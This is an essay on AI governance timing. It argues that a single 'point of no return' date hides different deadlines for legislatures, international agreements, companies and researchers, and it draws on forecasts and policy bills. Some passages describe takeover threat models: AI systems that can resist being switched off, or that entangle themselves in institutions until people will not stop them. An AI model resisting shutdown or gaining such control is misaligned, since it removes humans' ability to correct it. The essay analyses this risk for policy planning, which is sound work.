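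Different actors have very different powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states jointly halt dangerous advances in AI while people keep using today's safe applications. A single company or legislature couldn't bring this about, because it can't bind developers abroad. But a company can decide tonight not to start a training run, and no group of states can make that decision as fast.

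### One end date, many start dates

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every actor's point of no return falls on March 1 of that year. Subtracting the lead times gives very different start dates:

| Actor and action | Lead time | Latest useful start date |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher writes a book or a doctorate | 5 years | March 2023 |
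| Two governments negotiate an agreement and bring it into force | 4.5 years | September 2023 |
| A legislature passes a law whose measures start after a delay | 18 months | September 2026 |
| An AI company waits before using a new model to build the next one | 90 days | early December 2027 |
| A government orders a company to cut off access to a model | 90 minutes | 10:30 p.m. on February 29, 2028 |

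The five years are the time Ord allows for a book, and the 90 days are the longest wait Amodei proposed in November. The 18 months come from the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count among the strongest so far. The shortest lead time also comes from a real case. In mid-2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off two of its most capable models everywhere outside the United States, as Garcia-Herrero and Dutta recounted in an opinion piece.

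With an assumed point of no return in March 2028, the SAFE AI Act had to pass by September 2026, because its measures would start 18 months after passage. That deadline had already passed when its sponsors published an outline on November 19, 2026, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft about two weeks later. But legislators can change the delay. If they pass the bill in June 2027, an 18-month delay would start its measures in December 2028, nine months too late, while a nine-month delay would start them in March 2028.

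The 18 months also don't include the time it takes to pass a law, which is harder to predict. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) describes how another bill, the FRONTIER Act, went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject. The bill still hasn't become law more than four months after it was introduced.

Even one government contains actors with very different lead times. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, less than four weeks after Hashim and colleagues reported the deadline. The delay in the bill is 18 months, while Anthropic got 90 minutes. The quick measures are weaker in one respect, since a president can withdraw an order as fast as he gave it, while a law usually stays in force after the political mood changes.

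So far the objection does not undermine the idea of a single point of no return. The table uses one end date throughout, and subtracting each actor's lead time from it gives the different start dates. The objection is stronger if the end dates themselves differ.

### Why the end dates differ

People who work on safety inside an AI company may lose their influence first. Gabriel Alfour, who wrote *AI timelines and points of no return*, has argued that even a single employee has some bargaining power, but that it shrinks as more safety-minded researchers become willing to take the job. An automated researcher would be the extreme case, because a company that no longer needs human researchers has little reason to make concessions to keep them. March 2028 could be about the right date for these employees if OpenAI meets its target.

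A legislature could still have most of its powers on that day. It could tax the company, fine it or order it to shut down a data center, and it would keep those powers until somebody could defy or prevent such an order. A group of states might keep its powers even longer, since it can act after one member has lost its independence. Governments outside the United States may lose their influence sooner than Washington does. The 90-minute order showed them that they had no say over whether their citizens could use the two models.

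Suppose a law still helps if its measures start by March 2030, and an agreement between states still helps if it is in force by March 2032. If the measures start 18 months after the law passes, it has to pass by September 2028. If the agreement takes four and a half years, governments have to start work on it by September 2027, a year before the law has to pass. A planner who used March 2028 as the deadline for both to take effect would conclude in December 2026 that it was too late for either, although governments would still have nine months to start work on the agreement and legislators would have 21 months to pass the law.

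### The hard and the soft point

Alfour's October 2025 essay distinguishes a hard point of no return, after which people can't turn AI systems off, from a soft one, after which they no longer will. He thinks people underrate the soft one and that it is quite likely to come first. It can happen when AI becomes entangled with the economy, military systems, geopolitics or even romantic relationships.

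The hard point is close to a single date for everyone. An AI that can stop the United States from switching it off can presumably stop Belgium too. The dates could still differ somewhat, because a system might be able to resist its developer's security staff well before it could resist an army.

The soft point has no such common date. A country whose banks, ministries and armed forces all depend on AI may reach it years before one that hardly uses the technology. The second country would stay willing to act for longer, but it probably has no frontier data centers to turn off. Its later deadline therefore helps less than it appears to, unless it can influence countries that do have them.

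Alfour's essay also describes earlier points of no return that he believes individual countries have already passed. He thinks a single G20 member could once have made it a priority to ban superintelligence and its precursors, and that any Western country could have decided to fight off the big technology companies and lead a collective effort. He now finds it hard to imagine a country that would both act alone and lead others. He still sees a chance for countries acting together, and has written about how middle powers may prevent superintelligence. His position therefore depends on separate deadlines, since he thinks the one for a lone country has passed but a coalition still has time.

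A commenter disagreed about the lone country, arguing that China's leader, for example, could order a secret study, conclude that superintelligence had to be stopped, and demand international negotiations under threat of nuclear war. If the study found a realistic way for China to stop superintelligence alone, he could order a secret project to do that instead. In a democracy, voters could elect opponents of AI, or incumbents could change their position under pressure. The commenter admitted that none of these scenarios was pleasant and that even a successful ban might not stop a small developer.

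These scenarios counter only half of Alfour's claim. A nuclear threat shows that a country could act alone, but other countries probably wouldn't see the threat as leadership. The election is a better counterexample because the new government could set strict rules at home and invite other countries to copy them.

### Can political will come back?

The same commenter had objected that political will fluctuates, and Alfour had answered that at a soft point institutions would be too captive for it to return. Events in the United States over the past year support the commenter more than Alfour, because Congress has done things that captive institutions would be unlikely to do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Before then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the national security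 risks of AI, and their main response to AI had been to try to override state safety laws. By December, Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and members had harshly criticized Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at a series of hearings.

Alfour could answer that the real test comes when a government tries to halt something profitable, and no American law has done that yet. He could add that the economy will depend on AI much more in 2030 than it does now. The recovery shows only that the United States hadn't passed a soft point by the spring of 2026.

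Renewed political will can also produce the wrong policy. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht criticizes people who answer every doubt about the politics of their proposals by predicting that some AI-driven event will soon make the proposals popular. He compares this to French defense policy. In 1940, German forces bypassed France's fortified line by going through the Ardennes. In his view, even the loudest wake-up call had only led France to build an outdated defense.

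Congress came close to a mistake of this sort in the summer. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Legislators had time to fix the problem, which they might not have had if the alarm had come a few weeks before the point of no return.

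A single legislature can even have two windows at once. In September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections was essentially shut. A month later, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the window for AI policy felt wide open. They could both be right, because Everett and Gold were writing about the congressional calendar and Hashim about the political mood. Hashim worried that a weak law could close the window by making stronger regulation harder to pass later. If he is right, legislators can lose the chance to regulate AI well by passing a weak law, even if no AI company has captured them.

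Slow actors can fail repeatedly even if political will always comes back. Suppose that a government willing to restrict AI has a 30% chance each year of losing interest. A law that takes one year to pass has a 70% chance of getting through before that happens. An agreement that takes four years needs two governments to stay interested the whole time. If their moods are independent, the chance is

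0.7⁴ × 0.7⁴ ≈ 6%.

If the negotiations take only two years, it rises to 24%. These figures are too pessimistic if talks can resume where they left off, and the two governments' moods probably aren't independent, since the same incident can frighten both. Even so, a group of states could fail for decades without passing a point of no return. Preparation that shortens the talks would then help more than a better estimate of the final date.

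### How long an agreement takes

Oliver Guest, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, made one of the few serious attempts to estimate a lead time for a specific actor. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023) defines a risk awareness moment as the time after which the relevant audiences are so concerned about extreme risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The relevant audiences depend on the measure. AI companies might agree on safety rules once their leaders are worried, whereas national regulation needs worried officials and perhaps a worried public. Some audiences may never have such a moment, for example if AI advances too quickly for the public to change its mind.

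In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023), Guest applied the idea to a possible agreement between the United States and China to regulate the training of dangerous models. He started from the time it took to negotiate five kinds of past agreements and weighted them by relevance:

| Past agreements | Weight | Average negotiating time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the USSR or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years |
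| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is about 4.5 years. It falls to 3.3 years if the row for the safeguards agreements, in which countries without nuclear weapons accepted international inspections, is removed and the other weights are scaled up. Guest settled on about four years from the risk awareness moment to a signature, mainly because he expected frightened officials to hurry. His 90% interval was two to eight years. He gave a 70% chance that countries would bring the agreement into force, or informally follow most of it, within six months of signing. The 4.5 years in the table of start dates is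 his four years plus those six months.

The averages measure only how long success takes. Guest estimated its likelihood separately. Even if elites and the public in both countries were alarmed and advocates pushed hard, he gave only about a 40% chance that the two governments would seriously negotiate, the product of a 60% factor and a 70% factor. Other estimates are lower because they assume less alarm. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 16% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25% by 2035. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks on a pause would produce a well-designed one if the United States approached China today, though he considers such an approach very unlikely under Trump.

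Guest's timeline starts with a risk awareness moment, and it isn't clear that one has happened. If the shift that Bullock describes was one, the timeline started in April 2026, and the two governments would probably sign between April 2028 and April 2034. Even the earliest date is a month after the assumed point of no return. But Trump's rejection of any global scheme to control AI suggests that officials in Washington are alarmed about some AI risks but not ready for extreme international measures. China's leaders might not need to be equally alarmed, because Guest thinks one worried country could be enough if it offered the other something in return for joining.

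He also gives a reason to expect little time between the alarm and the catastrophe. An AI disaster short of an existential one, or AI systems that look very powerful, would be most likely to frighten governments. Systems that can do either may be close to being able to do much worse. If so, governments may be the last to start, despite having one of the longest lead times.

Guest didn't finish calculating the chance of an agreement in time, because he hadn't estimated when the alarm would come or when the point of no return would follow it. He recommended working in the meantime on ways to monitor how much computing power developers use, so that negotiators would have less to work out later.

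Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* divides the deadlines by problem. It discusses a period in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of progress takes only a few years. The paper argues that people can leave some of the resulting problems to aligned superintelligence, but have to agree on how to share power and reform slow-moving institutions before the rapid progress begins. One legislature may therefore be years late for one task and have no urgent deadline for another, as long as somebody solves alignment.

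### Whose date do forecasters quote?

Defenders can reply that Kokotajlo's definition already allows for different deadlines, since its "we" can be a group or even a single person, as he stressed in the comments under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. A legislature can have one date and a group of twenty states another. Someone who works out their own date before starting a doctorate is using the idea as he meant it.

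The definition still holds under this reply, but forecasters don't use dates that way. The AI Futures Project publishes dates for capability milestones and Ord publishes dates for transformative AI, and neither factors any group's influence into the forecast.

Alexander forecasts a point of no return for humanity, after which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to kill everyone at once, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes less than three years after AGI, a 50% chance that it comes within ten years, and a 75% chance that it comes within fifty. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031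 and the point of no return comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

Kokotajlo warned that the point of no return might come years before superhuman AI, while Alexander expects it years after AGI. They may not disagree, because Kokotajlo was writing about a small community that could lose its audience, and Alexander about everyone alive. But a campaigner who plans around Alexander's date could start ten years too late, and a government that plans around Kokotajlo's could give up while it still has an army, a budget and the power to switch off data centers.

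This labeling problem is easy to fix. A forecaster can write "the point of no return for the US Congress" and say which powers Congress would have to lose. Forethought comes fairly close to this when it gives safety researchers and funders different advice about which timelines to prepare for. The defenders are right about the definition, but until more people label their forecasts this way, the critics are right that in practice a single date hides different deadlines.

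### When one date is good enough

A common date does harm only if it changes somebody's decision. If an actor's true end date is *E*, the common date is *D* and the lead time is *L*, the actor should start by *E* − *L* but will think it has to start by *D* − *L*. The mistake affects what the actor should do today only if today falls between those two start dates.

With the dates assumed earlier, the agreement between states is in this position. Its deadline is September 2023 by the common date and September 2027 by its own, so a planner who uses the common date will wrongly abandon it. The doctorate, if it is meant for legislators, is not in this position because both of its deadlines (March 2023 and March 2025) have passed. The 90-day wait is not in this position either, because nobody has to begin it for another year on any of these dates. A planner can check this without knowing the true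 dates exactly.

How often the mistake matters depends on how far apart the end dates are, which depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. If an automated researcher led to a hard point of no return within a year, no actor's end date could come more than a year after the employees', and one date would serve nearly everyone. Slower progress would leave more time between the end dates. Suppose AGI arrived in March 2028 and safety researchers lost their influence on the same day. By Alexander's estimates, which he calls hand-wavy, there is a 75% chance that humanity would still have at least three years. That is enough time for the 18-month law. An agreement that takes 4.5 years would need three years and three months after AGI arrived, even if governments started work now.

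Later end dates help only if the actors can replace one another. The later deadline counts if either a legislature or a coalition of states could prevent the catastrophe alone, but the earlier one counts if both have to act. Kokotajlo thinks American regulation should come first because it would make a deal with China easier to get, whereas the China hawks he described to Lawfare want China to commit first. If he is right, both have to act. Negotiations that have to start by September 2027 might first need an American law in force, and if the law took 18 months to take effect, Congress would have had to pass it by March 2026. A plan that needs both actors would then already be late, even though each still had time by its own deadline.
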